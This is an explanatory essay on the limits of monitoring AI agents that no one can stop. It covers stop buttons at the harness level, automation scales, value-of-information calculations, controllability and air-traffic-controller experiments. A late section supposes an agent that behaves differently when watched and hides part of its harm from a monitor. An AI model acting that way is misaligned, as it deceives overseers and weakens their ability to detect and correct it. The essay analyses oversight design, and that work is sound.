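# The value and limits of monitoring an AI system without the power to stop it

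## What it means to monitor without the power to act

Monitoring means observing a system while it runs. The monitor can be a person or a program, and the system can be an autopilot, a refinery, a drone or a piece of software. Monitoring counts as a safeguard because someone who notices a fault can often correct it. But many monitors can see what the system is doing and cannot change it, or can change it only after the damage is done.

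In an invented example, the owner of a small company sets an AI agent to tidy the shared files overnight and follows each step in an app on her phone. She sees that the agent has mistaken a folder of signed contracts for duplicates and has started deleting them. She presses the app's Stop button, but it doesn't work, and the agent keeps deleting files. By the time she has found her laptop and logged in, the folder is empty. She saw the mistake almost as soon as it began, but she lost every contract in the folder, as she would have if she had been asleep. Still, she knows which contracts were deleted, and that may be useful the next morning.

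### What there is to see and what there is to stop

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools that change files, accounts or other systems. It is built around a language model, which on its own only writes text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the "harness", the program around the model that turns this text into action. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out any action requested in it, sends back the result, and repeats until the work is done. When the agent in the example deletes a contract, the model writes a request to run a delete command (a "tool call") and the harness runs the command.

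A monitor can therefore watch the tool calls, the changes they make, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, and the final answer. The reasoning is useful because it can reveal a plan before the agent deletes the first file. But the owner sees only what the harness reports, and the report can be wrong. Joshi lists ways this happens. When two tool calls run side by side and the second finishes first, a poorly designed display marks the wrong line as done. The history may record an error as "completed", so a failed job looks successful. A command from an abandoned reply can keep running even though the model has no record of it.

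Stopping the agent is harder than the button suggests. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, counts at least six places where someone can halt a running agent, and something survives a halt at each:

- Stop the model from producing text, and the harness may still carry out instructions it already holds.
- Cut off one tool, and the program may retry or take another route.
- Shut down the server that runs the program, and the program can start again elsewhere.
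- Take the model's own servers offline, and the program keeps running with its tool calls already issued.
- Withhold the processors underneath, which in practice means export controls, and the restriction bites on buying chips, not on using those already installed.
- Cut the power, and the logs that would show what happened may go with it.

Different parties usually control these switches, including the model provider, the organisation that deployed the agent, and the cloud operator. None of the six halts can recall a sent email or reverse a payment.

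Perez's list is a legal overview and doesn't include tests, but Joshi offers a small one. Joshi's core rule is that no new tool and no new request to the model may start after a stop. Scripted tests had confirmed that Crewroom, Joshi's own harness, follows this rule, but it still failed the item on stopping when Joshi scored it against a full checklist. This is one builder's assessment of one program, so it is weak evidence about other products, but it shows that a stop can pass its main test and still have gaps.

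*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a fuller standard. It asks that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning. Typing "stop" into a chat window doesn't meet that last requirement, because it only gives the model more text to take into account. A working stop button acts on the harness, the software that runs the model, so it takes effect whatever the model writes next.

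### Permission, means and the five situations between them

Actuation authority is the permission and the practical means to change what a system does, whether by blocking, redirecting or undoing its actions or by pausing it or shutting it down. Someone can easily have one without the other. The owner had every right to stop her own agent but no way to do it. A junior technician with the administrator's password might have been able to stop it without being authorized to.

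Perez found gaps in both authority and technical capacity among about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models coded independently. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop looked possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and for agents. The proportions are rough because the models were judging from incident reports what could have happened. They still suggest that granting a right to intervene and building a means to intervene address different problems.

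What a monitor can do once a fault is in view falls into five situations.

A monitor with *no authority* can watch the system but can't change it or prompt anyone else to. The clearest example is a person who watches a read-only display and has nobody to call.

With *advice only*, or advisory monitoring, the monitor can inform or recommend, but another party decides and acts, so the value of the advice depends on who receives it. Perez recounts that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown but reserved the power to order one for the qualified operator in charge of the unit.

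*Authority that is too slow* works, but only after the harm has occurred. This happens when intervention latency is longer than time to harm. Time to harm runs from the first visible sign of a failure to the point where nobody can prevent its damage any longer. Intervention latency runs from the same sign to an effective change in the system, and includes the time needed to notice, decide and act. If the agent needs forty seconds to empty the folder and the owner needs two minutes to reach her laptop, she cannot stop it in time, even with her administrator's account. Institutions also have intervention latency. A US federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a plant cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must first ask a court for an order.

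Authority can also be *ineffective or too blunt*. A stop is ineffective if it closes the chat window but leaves the delete command running. It is too blunt if it works but has side effects that make people hesitate to use it or that harm bystanders. For example, in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

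Someone has *effective authority* when they have both the permission and the means to act in time and without unacceptable consequences, but they may still not act. In February 2026, at a station near Boston, riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button beside him.

Whether a monitor can stop an AI system depends on the type of failure as much as on the monitor's tools. A stop button may work against an agent that drifts off its task over an hour but be far too slow against one that empties a folder in seconds.

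### Supervisory control and Sheridan's ten levels

Long before language models, engineers worked on supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while automation does the moment-to-moment work. The engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues developed the idea in the 1970s for remotely operated undersea vehicles and arms, where a computer handled short stretches of work and a person stepped in now and then. The operator of SUPERMAN, an experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could take over by pulling on the control stick or freeze all motion with a STOP button. The handover still caused trouble, because the position of the operator's controls no longer matched that of the arm.

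Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use this history in *Humanwashing* to criticize the phrase "human in the loop". In Sheridan's systems, the person received information from sensors and sent instructions back to the machinery. In everyday use, someone kept "in the loop" is only told what is happening. Wilson and colleagues argue that because the phrase covers both meanings, a company can advertise a human in the loop even when that person changes nothing.

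The best-known attempt to grade such arrangements is the ten-level scale introduced in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The levels are paraphrased below.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do about that action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
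| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or leaves it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Withholds approval |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a limited time | Vetoes, if quick enough |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Nothing, but always learns of it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Nothing, but can ask |
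| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Nothing, and may never hear of it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

Level 5 is a gate, meaning that the system carries out an action only if the person approves it. If she doesn't respond, nothing happens. At level 6, the system acts unless she vetoes the action within a set time. She can use the veto only if she can intervene before that time runs out, so a system labelled level 6 with a very short window is level 7 in practice. From level 7 upward, the person has no power over the action, and the levels differ only in how much she learns about it.

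The scale grades one decision at a time, which is a significant limitation for AI agents because they make hundreds. A person who learns about one step after it happens can use that information to prevent the next, provided she can act between them. If she hears about each deletion only after it happens, she is at level 7 for every file, but with a working stop button she loses one file and saves the rest.

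The scale also fails to separate what the person knows from what the person controls. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Under this model, a designer can give a person excellent information but no part in the action. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the original levels more seriously than anyone expected.

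Newer scales for AI agents still include a user with almost no power to intervene. At the highest of the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user is an "observer" who can follow the agent through activity logs but can intervene only by using an emergency off switch. Buyers may struggle to find out what oversight or stop features a given product offers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and, according to Perez, found that developers disclose almost nothing about these features.

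### What a person needs in order to prevent harm

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the person overseeing the system, whereas scales of automation describe the arrangement between person and machine. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that someone serves that purpose if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including which action would help. She needs enough self-control to decide on a course of action and follow it through. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

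Most research on human monitors concerns the middle two conditions, epistemic access and self-control. Epistemic access is close to what psychologists call situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next. Self-control includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles and finds the work so dull that her mind wanders. Two known weaknesses in self-control are the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, and complacency, in which they check an automated system less than they should because it has usually worked.

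A powerless monitor lacks causal power, and Sterz and colleagues are firm that "a mere observer of the system" cannot do the job. They also exclude "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. The owner's phone is like the broken button, and an adviser whom nobody heeds is in the second position. An override that is available for only a split second may not count either, but a stop that halts an entire production line does, since an unattractive option is still a real one. Their definition also includes power over the system's effects. If the owner cannot stop the deletions but can restore the folder from a backup, she has that power, and her view of the list becomes useful again.

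The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, on their account, so a monitor without causal power is not to blame for failing to prevent the harm. People in that position seem to feel the same way. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than those who had one. They also felt less knowledgeable, which hints that power and knowledge are less separate in practice than in the definition, though people can feel they know less without having noticed less. People without power can still be blamed, however. Perez cites the term "liability sponge" for the front-line worker who takes the blame for an automated system without controlling it.

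Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reach a similar view of prevention, but they classify safeguards instead of people. Control works before or during operation and is part of running the system. Examples are a hard-coded limit, a sealed test environment and a person who must approve each step. Oversight either operates at the level of policy and governance or comes after the event, as in audits, accident reports and post-hoc reviews of records. They hold that oversight can prevent harm only through control. For example, an alarm that alerts a person to odd behaviour does not prevent harm until that person uses some control to respond.

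Live watching is a little hard to place in this scheme. Manheim and Homewood call it "active oversight" and say it works when the person understands the system and can intervene before the harm appears. Someone who watches in real time but can't intervene is, by their distinction, doing post-hoc review, as the owner on her phone was, with a delay of a few seconds.

They also suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a crude measure of supervision when nothing better exists. A monitor who can fix nothing scores zero, however much she sees. If she sees 95 percent of what an agent does, notices 90 percent of the failures in view and can fix 10 percent of those, the score is about 8.6 percent. Perfect coverage and detection would raise it only to 10 percent, whereas doubling the share of failures she can fix would raise it to about 17 percent.

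That zero correctly measures how much harm she prevents on the night, but it leaves out the list of lost contracts she has in the morning and anything she changes before she lets an agent near the files again. Sterz and colleagues likewise define effectiveness by risk reduction and acknowledge that oversight can have other aims, including accountability. So the definitions establish that a monitor who cannot act cannot prevent the harm she is watching, but they leave open what else she might achieve and which benefits of visibility depend on being able to act.

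## When information is worth something if nobody can act on it

In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is the most that someone should pay to have it before making a choice. To a single decision-maker who cares only about outcomes, a signal that can't change any of her choices is therefore worth nothing, however accurate it is. The reasoning is sound under those assumptions, but in practice a monitor who sees everything an AI agent does and can't stop it is often worth something.

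The engineer Ronald Howard developed the idea in 1966, partly in reaction to communication theory, where the amount of information in a message depends only on how probable the message was. Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, quotes Howard's example of two equally likely events, a stock market crash that wipes out a person's savings and a dinner of whale steak. News of either event carries the same amount of information in communication theory. Howard objected that this measure ignores the consequences, which are why uncertainty matters to someone who has to decide.

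### A signal that changes no choice

Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, set out the standard calculation. Let x be the unknown state of the world, p(x) its probability, and u(a, x) the benefit of taking action a when the state is x. Someone who must choose without knowing x can do no better than the action with the highest average benefit:

Best result without the signal = max over a of [ Σ p(x) · u(a, x) ]

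Someone who learns x first can pick the best action for each state, so she can expect the average of those best results:

Best result with the signal = Σ p(x) · [ max over a of u(a, x) ]

For a person who is neutral about risk, the value of information is the average benefit she expects if she chooses an action after learning it, minus the average benefit she expects if she chooses without it. Poh and Horvitz prove that this value is never negative, which makes sense because she can always ignore what she learns. If only one action is available, she takes it either way, so the two averages are equal and the value is zero, whatever the probabilities and benefits are.

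Suppose an operator has an AI agent at work on a job, and one run in twenty turns harmful. She can let the run continue or stop it, with these results:

| | Harmful run (5%) | Sound run (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let it continue | −100 | 0 |
| Stop it | −10 | −10 |

Without a signal, continuing averages −5 and stopping averages −10, so she lets every run continue. If she learns which runs are harmful in time to choose, she stops only those and averages −0.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 4.5 per run. If she has no stop button, only the top row of the table remains. She then averages −5 whether she watches or not, and any effort she spends watching leaves her worse off.

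Shachter and Heckerman (2016), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, compare what someone should pay a clairvoyant, who reveals an uncertain fact, with what she should pay a wizard, who can set it. The clairvoyant is worth nothing to the operator without a button, because she can't use what she learns to change the outcome. A wizard who could make every run sound would be worth 5. Shachter and Heckerman also describe the "value of revelation", which is how much better someone's prospects look once she learns that the fact took its most desirable value. If the operator learns that her run is sound, her expected result rises from −5 to 0. If she learns that it is harmful, it falls to −100. Weighted by their chances, the rise (0.95 × 5) and the fall (0.05 × 95) are both 4.75, so they cancel.

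A signal can be worthless even to an operator who can stop the system. If stopping costs 10 and a harmful run costs 100, she should stop a run only when the chance that it is harmful exceeds 10 percent. Suppose she has an alarm that is right 65 percent of the time, on harmful and sound runs alike. Sound runs are so much more common that only about 9 percent of the runs that set off the alarm are harmful. This is below the 10 percent threshold, so she should ignore the alarm. Marschak calls a source like this a "useless" inquiry. In this example the alarm is worth nothing until its accuracy passes about 68 percent, after which its value rises linearly to 4.5 at perfect accuracy. Improving a weak alarm can therefore help an operator, but only if she can stop the run.

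Information must also arrive before the decision it is meant to inform. Poh and Horvitz note that the value of information is undefined for facts that the decision itself brings about, since nobody can learn the result of a choice before making it. The owner of the contracts folder made her one real choice when she started the agent that evening. The deletions followed from that choice, so seeing them could not have informed it.

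### Better displays

If a person monitoring an AI system fails to prevent an accident, her organisation may respond by giving her a better display. The mathematician David Blackwell, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), defined one source of information, or "experiment", as more informative than another if, for every possible set of actions, anyone using the first can achieve any expected losses achievable with the second.

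This condition holds when the poorer source is a garbled version of the richer one, meaning that someone could produce the poorer readings from the richer ones by adding noise or dropping detail, without looking at the world again. An hourly summary compiled from a live feed is a garbled version of the feed, so the feed is at least as good for any purpose. Blackwell proved that garbling never helps. He also proved that, when the world has only two possible states, a source that is at least as good as another for every decision can be garbled to produce the other. Sherman and Stein extended this converse to sources with finitely many possible readings, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

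"At least as good" includes the case where two options are equally good. Blackwell treats an action as a list of losses, one for each state of the world. If the person monitoring has only one possible action, she faces the same list whatever she observes, so a perfect live feed is worth no more to her than a blank screen. His method also cannot rank every pair of monitoring systems. A system that misses fewer harmful runs but raises more false alarms than another may be better for an operator who loses little by stopping a run and worse for one who loses a lot.

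### Seeing a system and steering it

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines and processes on course, makes a similar distinction. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term "observable" to describe a system if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs. A system is "controllable" if someone can move it from any state to any other by choosing its inputs. A system can have either property without the other.

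Imagine two leaking water tanks standing on a single scale. Each loses water in proportion to how much it holds, and the second leaks twice as fast as the first. A tap feeds the first tank only. Engineers write such a system as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

where x lists the two water levels, u is the flow from the tap and y is the reading on the scale. The matrix A describes the leaks and has −1 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. B is (1, 0), because the tap reaches only the first tank, and C is (1, 1), because the scale adds the two together.

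A system with two unknowns is observable if C and CA lie on different lines through the origin. Here they are (1, 1) and (−1, −2), so the system is observable. The scale shows only a total, but because the tanks drain at different rates, a series of readings is enough to recover both levels. The system is controllable if B and AB lie on different lines through the origin. They are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which lie on the same line, so nobody can set the level of the second tank with this tap, however closely they watch it.

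Mathematicians call observability and controllability "duals" because transposing the matrices turns a test for one into a test for the other, but a system can have one without the other. Kálmán showed how to divide any linear system into four parts, according to whether each part is observable, controllable, both or neither. A lecture on the limits of control design by Automatic Control LTH (2019), a group at Lund University, covers parts that nobody can control or observe. A monitor without the power to intervene is watching a part that is observable but not controllable. Such a part may be harmless if it settles by itself, as the second tank does when it drains, but it is dangerous if its state grows.

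These tests apply to systems that follow known linear equations, which an AI agent does not. But the distinction between observing a system and controlling it also holds for AI agents. Adding sensors changes what is measured (C) but not how inputs affect the system (B).

### Why delay limits correction

Kálmán's definitions also don't account for corrections that arrive late. A person balancing a stick on her palm can see the stick and move her hand, but the stick keeps falling during the short delay between the two. *To react or not to react?* (2014) describes a simple model of people balancing virtual sticks, in which the tilt grows during this delay by a factor that depends on the length of the delay and how quickly the stick falls. A delay that is short compared with the time the stick takes to fall makes little difference.

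Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, derive a limit that skill cannot remove. In the worst case, the balancing system amplifies errors in what the person sees by a factor of at least e^(τp), where τ is the delay and p is the rate at which a small tilt grows. They take 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay. For a light stick with an effective length of one metre, p is about 3.1 per second, so the amplification is at least 2.6. Cutting the stick to a quarter of that length doubles p and raises the minimum to about 6.5, which is why a short stick is harder to balance than a long one.

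The limit also depends on where the person looks. If she watches a low point on the stick, the stick can appear still while it is moving. This raises the minimum amplification further, so a poor view and a slow response make each other worse.

In some systems, correction fails altogether beyond a certain delay. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, prove that if disturbances in a system grow exponentially, there is a maximum delay that any linear controller with fixed rules can tolerate. In theory, a controller whose rules vary over time can exceed that maximum. A stable system tolerates any delay, because it stays stable even with a controller that does nothing. So a slow monitor may be good enough for errors that fade, but not for errors that compound, as when an agent builds each step on a mistaken result from the last.

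### The time condition

For a failure that causes damage at a definite moment, the requirement is simpler:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The left side is the intervention latency, and a minute saved in any of its three parts counts the same. If a person notices a fault in one minute, waits twenty-eight minutes for approval and takes one minute to act, a faster alarm can save her at most one minute of the thirty. Marschak complained that statisticians of his day ignored whether collecting a sample took an hour or a month. He also pointed out that faster observation is wasteful if decisions are so slow that unused data pile up.

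Signs that appear earlier often reveal less. Poh and Horvitz prove that when one fact bears on the outcome only through a second, perfect information about the second is worth at least as much as information about the first, assuming both are known before the decision. With an AI agent, facts closer to the outcome usually come later. The agent's written reasoning may reveal a plan to delete files while there is still time to intervene, but the agent may not follow the plan. A list of deleted files is more certain, but it comes too late to prevent those deletions. An operator who waits for better evidence uses up the time she needs to act, a dilemma that researchers have studied in air traffic controllers.

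When harm accumulates, the time condition applies to each piece of damage separately, so a late stop still saves whatever is left.

### Counting the harms averted

A monitor averts a harm only if a run turns harmful, she detects it, and the intervention lands while someone can still prevent the damage. Multiplying the number of harmful runs by the chances of the other two gives the number of harms she averts. Stopping sound runs has a cost, which counts against the total:

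harms averted = harmful runs × probability of detection × share still stoppable when the intervention lands − cost of false stops

The damage from false stops has to be measured in the same unit as the rest of the formula, so a false stop that does a tenth as much damage as a typical harm counts as 0.1. The formula resembles Manheim and Homewood's product of coverage, detection and remediation, but it makes the role of time explicit.

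Suppose ten runs a week turn harmful and a monitor detects 80 percent of them. Half of the harms are complete within a minute of the first visible sign, 30 percent take between one and thirty minutes, and 20 percent take longer. Leaving false stops aside for now, three arrangements with the same monitor give very different results:

| Arrangement | Share still stoppable | Harms averted per week |
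|---|---|---|
| No authority to stop a run | 0% | 10 × 0.8 × 0 = 0 |
| A person who needs thirty minutes | 20% | 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6 |
| An automatic pause fast enough for 90% of harms | 90% | 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2 |

All three detect the same eight harmful runs. Perfect detection would raise the number of harms the slow person averts from 1.6 to 2 a week, while cutting her response time to one minute, with detection unchanged, would raise it to 4. An organisation that reports only how many failures its monitor detects would miss this difference.

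False stops reduce the benefit of both responses. Suppose the agent also completes 990 sound runs a week, and the monitor wrongly flags 2 percent of them, or about 20. If each false stop does a twentieth as much damage as one harm, together they do about as much damage as one harm a week. The automatic pause then has a net benefit of 6.2 harms prevented a week, while the slow person, if she stops the same sound runs, has a net benefit of only 0.6. A false stop does the same damage whether the real stops are prompt or late, but late stops prevent less harm, so a slow monitor can make fewer false stops before they outweigh its benefit.

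The formula must use the share of *detected* harms that can still be stopped, and its result is only as accurate as that figure. The example assumes that the monitor is equally good at detecting fast and slow failures. If the monitor mostly notices slow ones, the person with the thirty-minute response does better than 1.6. If the monitor usually notices failures only after they have done visible damage, even the automatic pause does worse than 7.2.

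### When there is a next run

The zero in the table covers only the runs that the monitor is watching. Suppose she still has no authority to stop a run, but the engineers who maintain the agent read her records, find a common cause of the failures and fix it. The fix halves the failure rate, so harmful runs fall from ten a week to five, even though nobody stopped a run. That reduction is about three times what the person with the thirty-minute response achieves. Adding the automatic pause would prevent 3.6 of the remaining five.

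This is consistent with the result from decision theory. The records had value for deciding how to set up the agent next time, though not for the runs they described, because nobody could change those runs any more. Marschak's analysis allows for this because it treats decisions as a sequence in which each step can use the remembered history. He also describes a general case, "earn while you learn", in which people decide at each step what to observe next.

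Old information can be useful in such a sequence if it comes from a situation like the one ahead. Marschak imagines someone in a Catholic country choosing on Thursday where to eat on Sunday. If she can't see the coming Sunday's menu, last Sunday's will help her more than Friday's, since restaurants serve different food on Fridays. Similarly, a month-old record of an agent deleting the wrong files may help an engineer more than yesterday's log of an unrelated job.

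Learning takes time, however, and if the repair takes four weeks, forty harmful runs happen first. In the sixth week, the monitor without authority overtakes the person with the slow stop button in total harms prevented. By the end of a year, her records have helped to prevent 240 harms, against about 83 for the slow stop. She deserves full credit only if the engineers would not have made the repair without her records. If user complaints would have led them to the same repair two weeks later, her monitoring prevented ten harms.

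The gain from a repair is the number of harmful runs that would otherwise have followed, multiplied by the share that the repair prevents. If the harm is irreversible and can happen only once, the first number is zero. Suppose an agent publishes a company's only trade secret. The engineers may learn why it happened and fix the fault completely, but the repair prevents nothing for that company because it has no other secret to protect.

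That conclusion can be too pessimistic in two cases. Smaller failures of the same kind may come first, and a monitor who records them gives the engineers a chance to act before the large one. Other organisations may also run the same agent and can learn from the failure. But if the first failure comes without warning and does its damage everywhere at once, it could only have been prevented or limited by someone who intervened while it was happening or took precautions without a record to learn from.

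### Other people, and systems that react

The value of zero also assumes a single decision-maker. A monitor without a stop button may be able to telephone someone who has one, and her warning is worth something if it changes what that person does. In the example above, if her colleague acts on only half of her warnings and takes thirty minutes from the first sign to the stop, the two of them avert 0.8 harms a week. Marschak allows for such arrangements by separating the person or machine that takes an action from the "meta-decider" who chooses the whole system of observing and deciding. A company can sensibly pay for a monitor who has no authority if her reports change what its managers do.

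A lone decision-maker can't lose by receiving free information, because she can ignore it. When other people are involved, though, she can lose if one of them receives it. For example, a supplier that discovers its customers can see every failure of its agent might cut back the logs.

People may also care about more than outcomes. Someone might simply want to know what happened to her files, or feel she owes her clients an explanation. These are real reasons to watch, even though watching doesn't reduce the harm.

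The last assumption is that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to work out when this should fail. It represents a decision problem as a diagram, with arrows for causes and for what the decision-maker can see. A fact has a "response incentive" if, under every optimal way of deciding, changing the fact would change the decision in some circumstances. This is possible only if the fact influences something the decision-maker observes and that observation helps it achieve its objective.

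In one example, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. Gender has no bearing on grades in this example, so the program has no incentive to respond to it, even though it receives that information. Race influences which high school an applicant attended, and the school helps predict grades, so the program can have an incentive to respond to race without receiving it directly. If the university withholds the name of the school, that incentive disappears.

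An AI agent has a reason to behave differently under observation only if it can detect some sign of being observed and if observation affects what it is trying to achieve. Observation has no such effect if nobody can stop the run, nobody will read the records and nothing will happen afterwards. A monitor who cannot stop the agent can therefore deter it only if her observations might lead to consequences later, such as a penalty, a repair or a decision not to use the agent again. This reasoning applies to ideal decision-makers facing a single decision. People may behave better simply because someone is watching, and a trained model may carry over habits from situations in which observation did matter, so experiments are needed to find out how they react.

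An agent's reaction to being watched can help or hurt. If the agent in the earlier example turned harmful a quarter less often when watched, monitoring alone would prevent 2.5 harms a week. But suppose it does as much harm as before and hides some of it, so that detection drops from 80 to 60 percent. The automatic pause then prevents 5.4 harms a week instead of 7.2. The monitor without authority prevents none at either detection rate, but her records become less reliable, and the engineers who depend on them may spend their time repairing the failures that the agent did not hide.

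## Experiments that take control away from air traffic controllers

Losing the power to intervene may or may not make a monitor worse at noticing failures. Simulations with air traffic controllers come closest to testing this directly, because the same controllers watch similar traffic with and without the power to direct it.

Plans for "free flight" prompted most of these experiments. Under ordinary rules, a pilot needs a controller's approval to change route, altitude or heading, except in an emergency. *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Endsley, Mogford and colleagues, 1997) reports that aircraft on fixed routes used only about 5 percent of the available airspace. In 1995 the US aviation advisory body RTCA proposed letting pilots choose their own course, altitude and speed and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Airlines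 hoped to save time and fuel. Controllers would mostly watch, and would step in only if the airspace became too crowded or if pilots could not resolve a conflict, meaning that two aircraft were on course to pass too close together. In 2022, controllers still made most tactical decisions themselves, according to *Monitoring* (2022), an article from CANSO, the trade body for air navigation services.

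### The same traffic with and without control

Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave controllers two roles in a simulator. In the active role, they looked for potential conflicts and resolved them by giving pilots instructions. In the passive role, they clicked a button when they saw a conflict and did nothing more. Each controller worked in both roles with moderate traffic, averaging 11 aircraft, and heavy traffic, averaging 17. The researchers used the same traffic in both roles but changed the routes, call signs and sector boundaries, so that easier conflicts in one role could not explain the results.

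The detailed figures for *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026) come from a set of notes on the paper. The notes give the number of controllers as 14, while the paper's abstract gives 18, and the percentages fit 14. Controllers missed about 65 percent of potential conflicts in heavy traffic and 15 percent in moderate traffic, with no significant difference between the active and passive roles. But they noticed conflicts later when they were only monitoring, giving an average of 197 seconds' notice, compared with 251 seconds in the active role. The delay arose only in heavy traffic, where it was almost two minutes.

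If the pilots then fail to resolve the conflict and the controller has to take over, she steps in almost two minutes later because of the delay. The size of the delay is uncertain, though, because controllers missed most of the conflicts in heavy traffic, and the timings there presumably cover only the third or so that they caught.

The passive role did not significantly reduce the controllers' workload. Metzger and Parasuraman suggest that watching traffic took less effort in the active role, but that the effort of resolving conflicts offset this. The evidence that the passive role impaired memory was weak. Controllers recalled 17 percent of aircraft altitudes after active control and 6 percent after monitoring, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and they recalled positions poorly in both roles.

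The US Federal Aviation Administration ran a similar experiment with 16 controllers from 12 centres (Willems and Truitt, 1999, *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*). Each controller worked four 30-minute scenarios, controlling traffic in two and only monitoring it in the other two. An aircraft entered the sector about every two minutes in light traffic and every minute in heavy traffic. The monitored traffic was a recording of an expert's work, so the participants could not change it.

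An experimenter measured situation awareness by telephoning the controller about every five minutes with a question, such as which of two named aircraft was higher. The radar stayed on, so the controller could look up the answer, and the researchers timed how long she took. Controllers took about twice as long to answer questions about the present when monitoring heavy traffic as in any of the other three conditions. They also picked up the telephone sooner than when controlling heavy traffic. Together, these results suggest that they were less busy when monitoring but less familiar with what was on the screen. Neither role nor amount of traffic made a difference for questions about the future, such as which aircraft would reach a point first.

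Controllers rated their workload lower when monitoring, and the rating stayed level through the session instead of climbing. After each scenario, they had to match labels to the aircraft on a frozen radar picture, and they matched more correctly when they had been in control. These results don't support the hope some people had that a lighter workload would free a controller's attention for the overall picture.

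The controllers did not notice the loss and rated their situation awareness about the same in both roles. An organisation therefore cannot find out whether a monitor has lost track of the situation just by asking her. She may also not realise that she needs help before she takes over.

Willems and Truitt suggest that monitors had less reason to plan the traffic, because they knew that pilots would follow their plan only by chance. If so, a lack of authority would directly weaken monitors' knowledge, because they would stop preparing to act. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the results well, since planning concerns the future and monitors answered questions about the future as quickly as active controllers did. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the analysis appears to treat each controller's three answers of a given type as coming from three different people.

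### Losing the work and losing the authority

Both experiments took away the controllers' authority over the traffic and also gave them less to do. A monitoring controller gives no instructions, hears no replies from pilots and doesn't check whether her last instruction worked. People tend to remember what they have done better than what they have watched, so the inactivity alone might explain the results.

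A cleaner experiment would separately vary the work controllers do and their power to intervene. Some controllers would do all the usual work knowing that nobody would carry out their instructions, and others would only watch, with full power to override the pilots. None of these researchers ran that comparison, but some took away part of the work and left participants with the power to intervene.

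Rantanen (1993), in *The Effect of Active and Passive Control on Air Traffic Controller Dynamic Memory*, tested 21 air traffic control students. In one scenario, they directed every aircraft. In the other, the aircraft followed preset routes while the students handled routine clearances and handovers and watched for deviations. They were told to intervene only if they saw a safety hazard. After about 20 minutes, Rantanen stopped the simulation and asked the students to write down from memory where each aircraft was and what it was doing. They got 37 percent of the scored details right after directing the traffic and 31 percent after monitoring it. Aircraft heading was the only individual detail with a significant difference, and the students predicted the situation two minutes ahead equally well in both roles.

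A pilot study of four professional controllers found no significant difference, although such a small sample could reveal only a very large one. The controllers had to restrain themselves from taking over the traffic. The memory test also required eight details about each of about ten aircraft, which was so demanding that many participants left much of it blank. Rantanen concluded that the results weakly suggested an advantage for active control but were inconclusive.

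A NASA experiment in May 2015 gives better evidence that inactivity matters by itself. In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues had eight retired controllers resolve conflicts that either they or software had found. When software did the searching, the screen hid all traffic until it found a conflict. The controllers issued an instruction within 30 seconds of detection in 59 percent of cases when they had found the conflict themselves, and in 49 percent when the software had. They could give the same instructions either way, so a loss of authority cannot explain the difference.

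The experiment's design may explain part of that gap. When the traffic reappeared, its labels often overlapped, and a controller might have had to tidy them before she could read them. When she found a conflict herself, timing began only when she reported it on the keyboard, which she might have done late. Hiding the traffic also took away information as well as work, whereas most people who monitor a system can keep watching it.

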